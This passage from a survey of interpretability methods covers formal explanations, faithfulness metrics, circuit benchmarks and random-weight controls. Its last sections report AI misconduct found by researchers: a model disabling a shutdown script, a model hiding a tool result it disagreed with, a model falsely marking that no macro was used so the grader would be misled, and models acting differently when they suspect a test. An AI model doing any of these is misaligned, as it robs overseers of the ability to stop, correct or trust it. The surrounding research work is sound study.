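2. It calculates a range of outputs for each box, discards boxes that cannot match the question, and splits the others until they reach a minimum size.
3. From a library of named conditions, such as "pole 1 angle low", it picks a small set that covers the remaining boxes.

If the user asks for a more abstract answer, the system enlarges or merges the boxes so that broader conditions fit. Smaller boxes give a more detailed answer. In a sample session, the system first answered the question about low torque with six descriptions, then gave 18 when the user asked for more detail. It answered another question with 32 descriptions, then reduced them to three when the user asked for a more abstract answer. In its formal mode, the system never leaves out a relevant case, but it may include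 irrelevant ones because the ranges it calculates are wider than the real ones.

Bayani and Mitsch ran more than 130 simulated conversations about the pole and about a model of computer usage, which was a polynomial rather than a neural network. Requests for a more abstract answer shortened the list of alternatives by a median of 2.5 for the pole and 7.5 for computer usage, and requests for more detail lengthened it by similar amounts. The requests therefore changed the level of detail in the right direction, but no people took part, so the experiment doesn't show that users find the level they need.

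The method would not work on a language model's activations because it begins by halving the range of every input. This gives $2^7 = 128$ boxes for the pole, but $2^{3584}$ for the residual stream of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

### Simplifying the network first

In *Explaining, Fast and Slow*, Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2025) vary the detail of the network. They look for a set of pixels that is enough to guarantee an image's classification. As long as those pixels keep their values, no small change to the others can alter the predicted class. Proving this for a set of pixels means covering infinitely many images, and the computation quickly becomes too slow as networks grow.

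One method merges neurons that behave similarly into a smaller network, which outputs a range of scores for each class. This range is guaranteed to contain the original network's score. If the predicted class's lowest possible score is above the highest possible score of every other class, the original network provably predicts that class too.

Their toy example has three inputs and three hidden neurons, and it predicts class 2. (It uses a simplified merging rule. The real method adds explicit bounds on the error from merging.)

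| Inputs held fixed | Hidden neurons | Range for class 1 | Range for class 2 | Proof succeeds? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 3 | all separate | 15 to 22 | 46 to 55 | yes |
| 2 and 3 | all three merged | 12 to 28 | 31 to 59 | yes |
| 3 | all three merged | 4 to 28 | 17 to 59 | no |
| 3 | two merged | 8 to 22 | 37 to 55 | yes |

With all three neurons merged, the method can prove that inputs 2 and 3 are enough, but it cannot decide whether input 3 alone is enough, because the two ranges overlap. It then looks for an input that changes the class. If that input also changes the original network's answer, the pixel has to stay in the explanation. If not, the overlap came from the merging, so the method separates some neurons and tries again. It starts with 10% of the original number of neurons and adds another 10% at each step.

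The table compares this with running the proofs on the full network. The explanation sizes are averages within a time limit, and smaller is better.

| Images | Weights in the network | Computing time saved | Pixels needed, full network | Pixels needed, with merging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 0.4 million | 41% | 409 of 784 | 204 of 784 |
| Objects (CIFAR-10) | 4.2 million | 36% | 449 of 1,024 | 308 of 1,024 |
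| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 0.6 million | 56% | 502 of 1,024 | 231 of 1,024 |

Given unlimited time, both procedures arrive at the same explanation, so merging saves work without weakening the guarantee. Anchors, a popular sampling method, is much faster, but at most a quarter of its explanations were sufficient. The guarantee covers only changes of up to 0.01 in a pixel's value, or 0.001 for CIFAR-10. The explanations also identify pixels without describing what the network does with them.

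### Freeing many pixels at once

Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues (2026), in *FAME*, try to avoid testing pixels one at a time. Two pixels may each be irrelevant alone and still change the class together, so it isn't safe to drop both just because each passed its own test. Their method calculates an upper limit, $c_{ij}$, on how much pixel $j$ could help a wrong class $i$ catch up with the predicted one. With $b_i$ as the limit on the wrong class's lead before any pixel changes (a negative number if it is safely behind), the method can free a whole set of pixels $A$ if, for every wrong class,

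$$b_i + \sum_{j \in A} c_{ij} \le 0$$

In effect, each wrong class has a budget that freed pixels use up. Suppose the budgets are 10 and 20, and three pixels would use (2, 8), (7, 4) and (3, 3) of them. The method frees the third pixel first, because it uses at most 30% of either budget, less than the maximum for the other two. It then frees the first. Freeing the second would bring the total for the first class to 12, above its budget of 10, so that pixel stays in the explanation. After freeing some pixels, the method can calculate tighter limits for the rest and try again.

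On four small networks, the full procedure was faster than VERIX+, the leading exact method, although the difference was negligible on one of them. Its explanations were smaller on three networks and slightly larger on the fourth, with 333 pixels against 313. Boumazouza and colleagues also tested a residual network for CIFAR-10 on which VERIX+ ran out of time or memory. A single pass freed only about 5 of 1,024 pixels, while repeated passes freed 476 in about half an hour. They report only 241 freed pixels for the full procedure and don't explain why it freed fewer than the repeated passes.

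This residual network has about 110,000 weights, fewer than any of the three networks Bassan and colleagues tested on the same kinds of images. Llama-3.1-8B has about 70,000 times as many weights as this network, so proofs about every input in a region are still far from feasible for language models, even with these shortcuts.

### Choosing the concepts

Another way to set the level is to choose the vocabulary. La Rosa and Gilpin (2025), in *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment*, describe neurons in image classifiers with short logical formulas, such as "(cat and white) or dog". The user supplies one or more lists of concepts, for example bird species, colours and body parts. A separate model marks where each concept appears in a set of images, and a search finds the formula of up to three concepts that best matches the places where the neuron is active. With $N$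 as the neuron's active area and $F$ as the area the formula covers, the score is the overlap

$$\frac{|N \cap F|}{|N \cup F|}$$

Earlier methods needed people to mark the concepts by hand, so the available datasets fixed the level of detail. With this method, the user can get another description of the same neuron by switching to a different list of concepts. For a neuron in a bird classifier, a list of species, shapes and colours showed which birds it responded to, and a list of body parts showed which parts of those birds it responded to. The search scored highest when it could combine all the lists.

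A list of concepts at the wrong level of detail gives poor results. La Rosa and Gilpin studied 2,048 neurons of the bird classifier, a ResNet50 with roughly 25 million weights. When they used a fixed list of everyday objects, the formulas for the strongest activations relied on concepts such as "bird" and "animal". These covered 67% of the neurons' active area, but only 3% of the area they covered was active. Concepts chosen for the task covered 19% of the active area, and 13% of the area they covered was active, which raised the overlap from 0.03 to 0.08. In a study with 100 participants, the task-specific descriptions were rated 4.3 out of 5 for relevance and the everyday ones 2.6, though participants thought the everyday concepts matched the images better.

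On 512 neurons of a smaller network for recognising places, the automatic markings gave an overlap of 0.08 for the strongest activations, slightly better than the 0.07 from human markings. All these overlaps are low, so even the best formula at its level can miss most of what the neuron does. If the user notices a missing concept, such as "shop window", they can add it and repeat the search, which will use it only if it improves the match. The marking model must also be able to recognise the concept, and it has trouble with abstract patterns.

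### Shorter proofs from better understanding

Proof length is a stricter way to compare descriptions of a whole computation. Suppose we want to prove that a network correctly answers at least 95% of the questions in some task. We can run it on every possible question, which requires no understanding of the network but takes too long when there are many questions. Someone who knows how the network works can write a shorter proof by covering many questions with one argument.

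In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained very small transformers, with one attention layer and no feed-forward layer, to output the largest number in a list. With 64 possible numbers, there are about 16.8 million lists of four and more than $10^{36}$ lists of twenty. The trained networks attend mostly to the largest number and copy it. A proof can use this to group the lists, for instance by their largest number, and check only the worst case that each group could contain.

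The team wrote 102 proof strategies and checked that they worked across 151 random seeds and four list lengths. For lists of four, the networks averaged 99.9% accuracy when run on every case. A proof whose length grew with the cube of the vocabulary size, instead of its fourth power, still guaranteed about 98%. A shorter one that relied more heavily on the mechanism guaranteed about 83%, and the shortest guaranteed less than half. The guarantees weakened, even though the networks' accuracy hadn't changed, because a short proof has to assume the worst about everything its description leaves out. More faithful descriptions led to tighter guarantees.

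These worst-case assumptions are also the main obstacle to applying such proofs to larger networks. The weights deviate from the mechanism in many small, unstructured ways. These deviations largely cancel out, but a proof that treats them separately has to assume that they all push towards the wrong answer. The resulting overestimate of the error grows with every step of the computation.

Later work extended the approach to other small networks. *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks* (2024) studied networks with one hidden layer that combine two reorderings of five objects. Its proof ran three times faster than checking every case and guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks. Explanations from earlier studies of the same task gave no useful guarantee, which exposed gaps in them. *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes* (2024) analyzed the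 feed-forward layer of a one-layer transformer by treating its neurons as the thin rectangles that approximate the area under a curve. These are all toy tasks with a known correct algorithm, and nobody has such an algorithm for most of what a language model does.

### Does a simple level always exist?

All these procedures search for a good level of description, so they can succeed only if one exists. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call this assumption the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. Its strong form is that people can understand everything important for the behaviour of a network that generalises, given enough time, good explanations and aids such as external memory. Its weak form is that they can understand most of the important behaviour. Ayonrinde and Jaburi think interpretability can succeed only if the weak form is true, but they don't argue that it is. They limit both forms to systems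 within some "explanatory complexity class", which they leave for others to define, so the conjecture isn't yet precise enough to test.

This approach would fail if networks relied heavily on "alien concepts", which no explanation could translate into human terms. Evan Hubinger's *Chris Olah's Views on AGI Safety* (2019) describes a hypothesis by Olah, an interpretability researcher, about when this might happen. Under this hypothesis, very simple models are easy to understand, but more capable ones pass through a "valley of confused abstractions", where their concepts are only half formed. The concepts become crisp and familiar near human ability, and increasingly alien far beyond it.

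Some evidence from image classifiers fits the rising side of the valley, since AlexNet's neurons are harder to interpret than those of the newer, more accurate InceptionV1. Cammarata's experiments fit less well. He credits the clearer neurons in his retrained InceptionV1 to its architecture rather than greater ability, and the concepts in his smaller networks were broad but not confused.

The results for language models are no clearer. In 2023, OpenAI's neuron descriptions scored worse on larger models, as we would expect on the way down into the valley. In 2026, Tigges and colleagues obtained good descriptions for a far more capable model, which would fit the way back up out of it, but the two studies' scores aren't comparable. A proper test of the hypothesis would need to apply one method to models that differ in ability but not in architecture.

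The best evidence that people can learn concepts beyond current human knowledge comes from chess. Four grandmasters studied new concepts from AlphaZero and got better at solving positions that illustrated them, so a concept can be absent from human play and still be learnable. This is weaker evidence that people can learn such concepts in general, because the researchers had first discarded concepts they could not teach to another neural network, and these might have included any that people could not learn.

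A network could also lack a short description even if people could understand everything in it. If it has memorised a million unrelated birthdays, for example, no summary is much shorter than the full list. Ayonrinde and Jaburi exclude such cases by restricting their conjecture to knowledge that generalises. Language models contain both memorised facts and knowledge that generalises, and nobody knows how much of their behaviour depends on each.

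## How are tests of faithfulness themselves checked?

Researchers test a description by using it to predict the network's behaviour, by rebuilding internal values from it, or by intervening on the parts it describes. A false description can pass any of these tests. To learn how easily this happens, researchers run the tests on networks whose workings they already know and on untrained networks.

### False descriptions that pass

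Sun and Toneva built some transformers that check lists of numbers by counting duplicates and others that check them by sorting. Both algorithms give the same answer for every list, so if we wrongly described a counting network as one that sorts, we would still predict its output at least 96% of the time, which is the networks' accuracy.

Rebuilding internal values is no safer as a test. If an activation consists of two numbers, any two directions that are not parallel can rebuild it perfectly, whatever the network stores there. Sparse autoencoders should avoid this problem because they can use only a few features at a time. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested this on artificial activations of 100 numbers, each made by adding up about 20 of 3,200 known directions. They gave each autoencoder the correct dictionary size and number of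 active features.

An autoencoder can explain most of the variance in activations while finding few of the true directions. When all the directions were equally common, three of the four autoencoder designs explained about 67% of the variance, but one of them found only 3 of the 3,200 directions. The fourth design, TopK, which keeps a fixed number of features for every activation, found 99.9% of the directions. When some directions were much more common than others, as in real text, all four designs explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK found 43% of the directions and the others found 7–9%, nearly all of them among the most common.

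Interventions can mislead as well. Imagine a network with three internal numbers. On every input, $r$ and $p$ both hold the answer to a yes-or-no question, as 1 or −1, and $q$ is 0. The output is $y = r + 2q$, and a positive output means "yes". The answer comes from $r$, and nothing reads $p$. Now suppose someone claims that the network reads the answer from the direction halfway between the $p$ and $q$ axes. With a "no" input as the base and a "yes" input as the source, replacing the part of $(p, q)$ along that direction gives

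$$(-1, 0) + (1, 1) = (0, 1), \qquad y = -1 + 2 = 1$$

The output changes to "yes", as the false description predicts. The opposite swap also works, so the interchange intervention accuracy is 100%. The replacement succeeded by giving $q$ a value it never has in a normal run. Replacing $p$ and $q$ together has no effect, which exposes the error. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) lists illusions of this kind, in which an intervention activates an alternative pathway, among the known failures of causal methods.

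### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Researchers have split the question of whether a circuit is faithful into several criteria. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to". In the circuit they found, some attention heads detect the repeated name, others steer attention away from it, and "name mover" heads copy the remaining name to the output.

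Let $F(C)$ be the average performance when only the circuit $C$ is intact, and $M$ the full model. Here, performance is the score of the correct name minus the score of the repeated one. The three criteria are:

- **Faithfulness:** the circuit performs like the model, so $|F(M) - F(C)|$ is small.
- **Completeness:** the two still perform alike after losing the same parts, so $|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$ is small for every set of parts $K$ in the circuit.
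- **Minimality:** every part $v$ matters in some situation, so there is a set $K$ for which $|F(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\})) - F(C \setminus K)|$ is large.

A small example shows why all three are necessary. Parts A and B of a model each work out the answer to a yes-or-no question and send 1 for "yes" or 0 for "no". The model answers "yes" if the sum of these two numbers is at least 1. A third part, U, does nothing. The correct answer is "yes" for half of the questions. $F$ is the percentage of questions the model answers correctly, and we ablate a part by setting it to zero.

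| Proposed circuit | Faithfulness gap | Largest completeness gap | Minimality score of the least useful part |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| A and B | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| A, B and U | 0 | 0 | 0 |

All three circuits are perfectly faithful. But the first omits B, which the model also uses, and the last includes a useless part.

When Wang and colleagues removed all the name movers from GPT-2, performance fell by only 5%, because backup heads took over the copying. They added eight of these backup heads to their circuit, which then achieved 87% of the model's performance. Removing random sets of heads, or all heads of one type, revealed only small completeness gaps. But when they searched for the worst set, they found gaps of up to 3.09, or 87% of the model's normal score of 3.56, so the circuit is faithful on average but not complete.

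The description of the circuit still led to a correct prediction about new inputs. Since the circuit relies on detecting the repeated name, repeating the other name as well should cause more errors. In such sentences, GPT-2 gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. Repeating the already repeated name once more, as a control, did not have this effect.

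Published circuits can also contain unnecessary parts. Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, found that two published circuits could each lose 20% of their edges (connections between components) with little effect.

### How the choice of ablation changes the score

In the example above, part A alone scored 100% because we set B to zero. If we instead give B the value it has on a randomly chosen question, B wrongly sends "yes" on half of the questions whose answer is "no", and the score for the same circuit falls to 75%.

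Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) found in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* that such choices strongly affect the GPT-2 result. Wang and colleagues had replaced the outputs of whole heads with averages at particular tokens. Replacing the values on individual edges instead gave much higher scores, with a median well over 100%. Scores were lower when the replacement values came from other prompts instead of averages, and when values were replaced at every token instead of particular ones. Scores also varied widely between prompts, with an interquartile range of up to 50 percentage points, so the 87% does not describe a typical prompt.

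Even a network with a known program may have no single correct circuit. Miller and colleagues examined a tiny transformer that calculates what share of the characters so far are "x". One of its edges carries only the positions of the characters, which are the same for every input. Setting this edge to zero destroys information the network needs, but replacing its value with one from another input changes nothing. Earlier researchers had counted the edge as part of the correct circuit, so the three search methods they tested, which all work by replacement, seemed to make mistakes. When Miller and colleagues defined the correct circuit by replacement too, all three methods found it perfectly. The choice of ablation is therefore part of the definition of the task. Zeroing the outputs of GPT-2's heads tests what makes the model predict a name at all, whereas replacing them with averages mostly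 tests what makes it predict one name over another.

### Causal scrubbing

Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) turns a description into a set of replacements that should leave the network's behaviour unchanged if the description is correct. For example, in the hand-built equality network from the section on causal abstraction, the neurons $h_1$ and $h_2$ are described as mattering only because they show whether the first pair of inputs is equal, and $h_3$ and $h_4$ as doing the same for the second pair. For the input $(1, 1, 0, 1)$, we take the values of $h_1$ and $h_2$ from a random input whose first pair is equal, and those of $h_3$ and $h_4$ from a random input whose second pair is unequal. The network still outputs "not alike", as it should.

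Scrubbing replaces the values of anything described as irrelevant with values from a random input. If someone claimed that only the first pair matters, we would take $h_3$ and $h_4$ from a random input. The network would then be right only half the time, which would refute the claim. An interchange intervention usually tests whether a replacement changes the output as predicted, while scrubbing tests whether the output stays the same when it should.

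Scrubbing's weakness is that it favours descriptions with too much detail. Suppose someone claims that $h_1$ and $h_2$ record the exact values of $x_1$ and $x_2$. This is false, because both neurons are 0 for the pair 0, 0 and also for 1, 1. But under this description, replacements can come only from inputs with the same first pair, so nothing changes and the description passes. Any description that treats everything as relevant passes for the same reason.

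Redwood applied the method to a small language model that continues repeated sequences and to a model that checks brackets. In larger networks, a full test requires treating every path from input to output separately. Miller and colleagues point out that the number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers, so the test often requires too much computation.

### Networks with a known circuit

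Researchers can check a search method by building a network that contains a known circuit. They write a short program in RASP, a language whose operations correspond to those of a transformer, and a compiler called Tracr converts it into weights. Compiled weights don't look like trained ones, so the benchmark InterpBench trains a new transformer to do the same computation in the same circuit, with more natural weights.

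A common score is the AUROC, the chance that the method ranks a random edge from the true circuit above a random edge from outside it. Guessing scores 0.5. Tan, Maynard and colleagues (2026), in *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?*, tried to add 30 networks to InterpBench and kept the eight that reproduced their programs well enough. They then trained a graph neural network, which passes information between connected parts of a graph, to recognise circuit edges from examples. On 16 networks it had not seen, its median AUROC was 0.946, against 0.926 for a version that considered each edge in isolation.

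These scores are high, but the method learned from artificial circuits and was tested only on them. Tan and colleagues limit their conclusions to this setting and know of no established way to obtain a unique correct circuit for an ordinary transformer.

### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) uses one network with a known circuit and four ordinary language models: GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5-0.5B, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. The main tasks are completing sentences with the right name, two-digit arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about an object's colour, and school science questions from the ARC dataset.

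One half of the benchmark compares methods for finding circuits. Each method supplies circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% to 100% of the model's edges. With $f(C_k)$ as the share of the model's performance that a circuit with a fraction $k$ of the edges recovers, the main score is

$$\mathrm{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(C_k)|\, dk$$

A perfect score is 0. Random circuits score about 0.75, as we would expect if they recovered nothing until they included the whole model. The table gives this score for three cases and the AUROC for the known circuit.

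| Method | Names, GPT-2 | Names, Qwen | Easy ARC, Llama | Known circuit (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random edges | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.44 |
| Exact patching of each edge | 0.02 | 0.49 | not run | 0.28 |
| EAP | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.11 | 0.73 |
| EAP-IG-inputs | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.11 | 0.71 |
| EAP-IG-activations | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.30 | 0.81 |
| Information flow routes | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.71 |

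Exact patching replaces the value on one edge at a time and measures the effect. Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates these effects from gradients, and its two IG versions use integrated gradients. Information flow routes compare vectors without intervening. EAP-IG-inputs performed best on average across the ordinary models.

The methods rank differently in the last column. Exact patching had the best score on GPT-2 but did worse than guessing on the known circuit, perhaps because it tests each edge separately and because Mueller and colleagues could run it on only a few examples. Information flow routes did as well as EAP-IG-inputs on the known circuit. With only one known circuit, we cannot tell which ranking is more reliable, but a method that finds faithful circuits evidently does not always find the true one.

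The main score also barely reflects the performance of small circuits, which are the ones a person could read. Circuits with up to 5% of the edges cover a twentieth of the range, so even if they recovered nothing, they would add only 0.05 to the score. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026), the faithfulness of EAP circuits of exactly this size in GPT-2 ranged from −0.85 to 0.40 even on the type of sentence used to find them, far below the ideal value of 1. A circuit for sentences with two people scored 0.07 on those sentences and −0.62 on sentences with three. Single components can be more robust. When Munigety reworded similar prompts, copying the output of one name mover from another run still restored 96% of GPT-2's preference for the right name.

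The other half of the benchmark compares ways of finding a variable, such as the position of the correct option in a list. The table shows interchange intervention accuracy at the best layer, in per cent.

| Variable | Distributed alignment search | Selected coordinates | Selected SAE features | Whole activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position of the correct colour, Gemma | 93 | 84 | 65 | 77 |
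| Position of the correct ARC answer, Llama | 84 | 82 | 67 | 72 |
| Continent of a city, Gemma | 85 | 71 | 72 | 62 |
| Carried 1 in addition, Llama | 65 | 58 | 55 | 45 |

Distributed alignment search usually did best, as expected, since it is the only method that learns its directions from the variable itself. Autoencoder features were generally no better than single coordinates of the residual stream. Mueller and colleagues call these coordinates neurons, but Cammarata and Tigges studied feed-forward neurons, so the result does not settle the debate about those. No method found clear evidence of a carried 1.

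*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that entrants in a competition based on the benchmark found better circuits by combining several methods and dropping components with unstable effects. Nonlinear maps were better at finding variables, but such maps can also succeed on untrained networks.

### Networks that have learned nothing

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found brain regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. They had run so many comparisons without correcting for chance that some were bound to show an effect. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends a similar check for neural networks by applying the same method to a copy with random weights. A finding that also appears in the copy is not evidence of anything the network learned.

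In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) compared sparse autoencoders for trained Pythia models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, to autoencoders for versions of those models with random weights. A language model labelled 100 features from each autoencoder, then used the labels to predict which tokens activate the features. For the largest model, the prediction scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. Scores fell almost to chance only when every token received new random numbers each time it appeared.

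This last control suggests an explanation. Even in a random network, the word "small" always enters as the same vector, and the layers transform it consistently. An autoencoder can therefore find a feature for "small", and the label will be correct. Many features of the random networks responded to a single word. In the trained networks, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, but the average label score did not reflect this difference.

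According to the forum post *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, several interpretability researchers replied that the results were valid but partly due to the labelling procedure. This is compatible with the paper by Heap and colleagues, which claims only that a high average score cannot prove that autoencoders find more in trained networks than in untrained ones.

Korznikov and colleagues kept the trained network and randomised part of the autoencoder. In one version, each feature's direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction. On Gemma-2-2B, this version's scores were close to a normal autoencoder's for labels (0.88 against 0.90), detecting concepts with single features (0.69 against 0.72) and editing facts (0.73 against 0.72).

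The restriction still leaves room for learning, because a direction with a similarity of 0.8 to a random one can also have a similarity of 0.6 to a useful one, far above the 0.02 or so that is typical of two random directions in this model. Completely fixed directions are a fairer control. They explained 58% of the variance, compared with 85% for a normal autoencoder, and scored 0.57–0.62 on editing, compared with 0.72–0.74. In one setting they detected concepts just as well, probably because some of the 73,728 features will match a concept by luck. The reconstruction and editing scores are therefore some evidence of learning, but only to the extent that they exceed the random version's scores.

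### Changing the texts

A description can also fit one collection of texts and fail on another. In 2021, Bolukbasi and colleagues examined neurons in BERT, an early language model, by reading the sentences that activated each neuron most strongly. The sentences from one dataset often shared an obvious theme, but the same neuron seemed to have a different theme in another dataset. Each dataset contains only a narrow range of sentences, so it can show just one part of a more complicated pattern.

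New passages from the same dataset would not reveal this problem, since they have the same gaps. A control with random weights would not help either, because the neuron's response may come entirely from training.

### What each test rules out

| Test | What a pass rules out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting outputs | Algorithms that give different answers on the tested inputs | Other algorithms with the same answers |
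| Predicting when a unit fires | Labels unrelated to its activity on those texts | Its activity on other texts, and whether the network uses it |
| Rebuilding activations | Descriptions that lose most of the activation | Whether their parts are the network's own |
| Interchange intervention | Variables whose replacement has the wrong effect | More detailed variables, and routes that are normally inactive |
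| Circuit faithfulness | Circuits that cannot do the task under that ablation | Backup parts, and results under other ablations |
| Completeness | Missing backups that matter for the tested sets of parts | Sets that nobody tested |
| Minimality | Parts with no effect | Whether the parts do what the description claims |
| Causal scrubbing | False claims that something is irrelevant | Unnecessary or false detail |
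| Network with a known circuit | Search methods that fail even there | Whether they work on ordinary networks |
| Network with random weights | Findings that do not depend on training | Whether the network uses what it learned |

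## Which level of description serves which purpose?

How much detail a description needs depends on what someone will do with it. A rough sentence can be enough for finding a fault in the training data, because it only has to suggest where to search. To explain why a model wrote a specific number, a researcher has to compare the influences on that number. A company that monitors a model in use needs a result for every token with almost no computation, even if that result is a single score with no explanation.

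### Tracing a behaviour to its training data

Early training versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in another language. One message that mentioned vodka got an answer in Russian, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found evidence that the word "vodka" wasn't the cause. They used a natural language autoencoder (NLA), which puts activations into words. Its descriptions mentioned Russian at tokens before "vodka", where activations can't depend on the later word. The model also still answered in Russian when the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne".

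They then counted references to languages in the descriptions for five conversations, which had switched to Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic and Spanish respectively. In each one, the descriptions mentioned that language well before the model used it, and almost never mentioned any other foreign language. The descriptions suggested that the model had fixated on the idea that the user was not a native English speaker.

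This pointed to a specific fault in the translation of training examples. If someone translated a Russian question into English but left its answer in Russian, a model could predict the answer's language only from faint hints about where the question came from. Enough such examples would teach a model to guess each user's "real" language. The team later found examples like this in the training data.

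Many details in NLA descriptions are false, but that did little harm here because the team used the descriptions only to decide what to look for. A false detail would have led to a wasted search. The faulty examples they found strongly support the explanation, although the direct test would be to retrain the model without those examples and see whether the switching stops.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also used NLAs to investigate "answer thrashing", in which Opus 4.6 kept giving a wrong answer, such as 48, while its written calculations consistently came to 24. They already suspected that the model had memorised maths problems with incorrect answers.

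Some questions about a model's behaviour can be answered without looking inside it. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels, Conmy and colleagues (2025) describe how their team at Google DeepMind studied why Gemini 2.5 Pro resisted shutdown. The model was solving a series of maths problems and learned that it would be shut down before it could finish them. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when asked to allow the shutdown. The team read the model's written reasoning, which suggested that two conflicting instructions had confused it. When they stated in the prompt that shutdown took priority over everything else, the model always complied. An explanation in everyday words, tested by changing the prompt, answered the question, so the team did not need to describe the model's circuits.

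### Explaining one answer

In another test, a user gave Opus 4.6 an arithmetic problem whose answer is 491 and asked it to use a code tool. The researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The system prompt described tool results as hidden from the user but included an instruction to report them accurately. Opus 4.6 answered 491 and didn't mention that the tool had returned 492.

The model may have produced this output because it misread the tool's result, trusted its own arithmetic, or set out to deceive the user. The NLA descriptions supported the second explanation, suggesting that the model had worked out 491 before it called the tool and later returned to that answer. They also referred to deception and to an incorrect answer, but only at the token where the model misreported the result. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore think that the model noticed the discrepancy as it wrote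 and had not planned to deceive.

A set of descriptions can suggest such a story, but it can't show how much each earlier value contributed to the answer. To measure this, the team made an attribution graph from sparse autoencoder features. Features for numbers ending in 91 were active on the original problem, before the tool call, and a feature for numbers ending in 92 was active on the tool's output. Both influenced the final answer, but the 91 features influenced it more.

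The graph makes a misreading unlikely, because the model represented the tool's result. It also supports the claim that the answer came from the model's own calculation. It doesn't test whether the model was deceptive, since a model that meant to hide the tool's result could have relied on the same stored 491. The graph's estimates come from gradients, so a stricter test would suppress the 91 features and check whether the model then reports 492.

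Claims about intent are harder to check. While auditing Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic found a training transcript in which the model was told not to use macros, used one anyway, and added a line setting a variable called "No_macro_used" to true. The NLA descriptions described the variable as a way to mislead whoever was grading the task, though the model's written output contained none of this reasoning. Anyone can verify from the output that the variable was set incorrectly, but to check the motive, a reader would want an intervention like the steering experiment on rewards for even numbers.

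### Measuring whether a model suspects a test

Safety tests are useful only if the model behaves in them as it would in ordinary use. A model that recognises a test may behave better than usual. Researchers mostly notice this when the model writes that it may be in a test, but it could recognise a test without mentioning it.

One of Anthropic's tests checks whether a model will resort to blackmail after learning that an engineer plans to shut it down and is having an affair. In one run, Opus 4.6 declined and wrote nothing about being tested, but an NLA description included the words "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

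To quantify such observations, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took 50 random tokens from each of the model's responses and had a language model judge the description for each one. A response counted as aware if at least one of its 50 descriptions referred to a test. The judge had to distinguish references to a test, such as "Thinking through a complex GPQA-style question", from remarks about format, such as "Indian chemistry exam format". (GPQA is a set of hard science questions used to test models.) Two researchers labelled 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with the judge on 97% of them.

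By this measure, awareness exceeded 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations. On 7 of those 10, the model never expressed suspicion in writing. Written suspicion exceeded 5% only on the blackmail test.

These percentages are hard to interpret because a response counts as aware if the judge flags any one of its 50 descriptions. If the judge wrongly flagged one description in a thousand, about 5% of responses would count as aware by mistake. The rule can also miss real cases. If only 10 tokens in a response of 5,000 show awareness, a sample of 50 includes at least one of them about 10% of the time. Such misses probably help explain why the NLA measure was lower than the rate of written suspicion on the blackmail test. The researchers advise using the measure only to compare evaluations or conditions.

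No one can observe what the model believes, so they checked whether the measure changed after interventions that should make the model more or less likely to suspect it was being tested.

- **Tests and ordinary use.** They compared seven alignment evaluations and nine capability evaluations with real conversations. Of 50 coding sessions from inside Anthropic, the measure flagged two, both of which were about designing evaluations. They took this 4% as a rough noise level, but with so few sessions the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.5% to 14%.
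- **Steering.** They subtracted the activations on a neutral prompt from those on a matching prompt that told the model it was undergoing testing, and used the difference as a steering vector. On all six evaluations tried, adding the vector raised the measured awareness and subtracting it lowered the measure. This also held on evaluations where the model never wrote about a test.
- **More realistic prompts.** Claude rewrote the prompts of eleven evaluations. For example, an exam question about identifying a chemical became a message from someone who had just made the compound in a lab. Measured awareness fell or stayed the same in every case, although several of the differences were small enough to be noise.

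Šekrst and Geld accept that these results show the model has some internal state that differs between tests and ordinary use. But they argue that none of the three manipulations shows this state is a belief about being tested. A state that represented how artificial a prompt is, or whether it is formatted like a benchmark, would change in the same way.

This objection is most convincing for the first and third manipulations, because both change how artificial the prompt looks. Steering leaves the prompt unchanged, but the researchers added the vector at every layer, including the one the NLA reads. The NLA could therefore have mentioned a test because the vector put that idea into the activation, whether or not the model used it.

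Changes in behaviour would be better evidence. An earlier model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, showed no misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing tests. Nanda and colleagues recount that when Anthropic researchers subtracted a steering vector for evaluation awareness, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. The direction therefore affected the model's behaviour, and the original 0% was misleading. But this doesn't prove that the direction represents a belief. Several other vectors also stopped the model from writing about tests but didn't make it resort to blackmail, so what a model writes about a test and how it acts in one can change separately.

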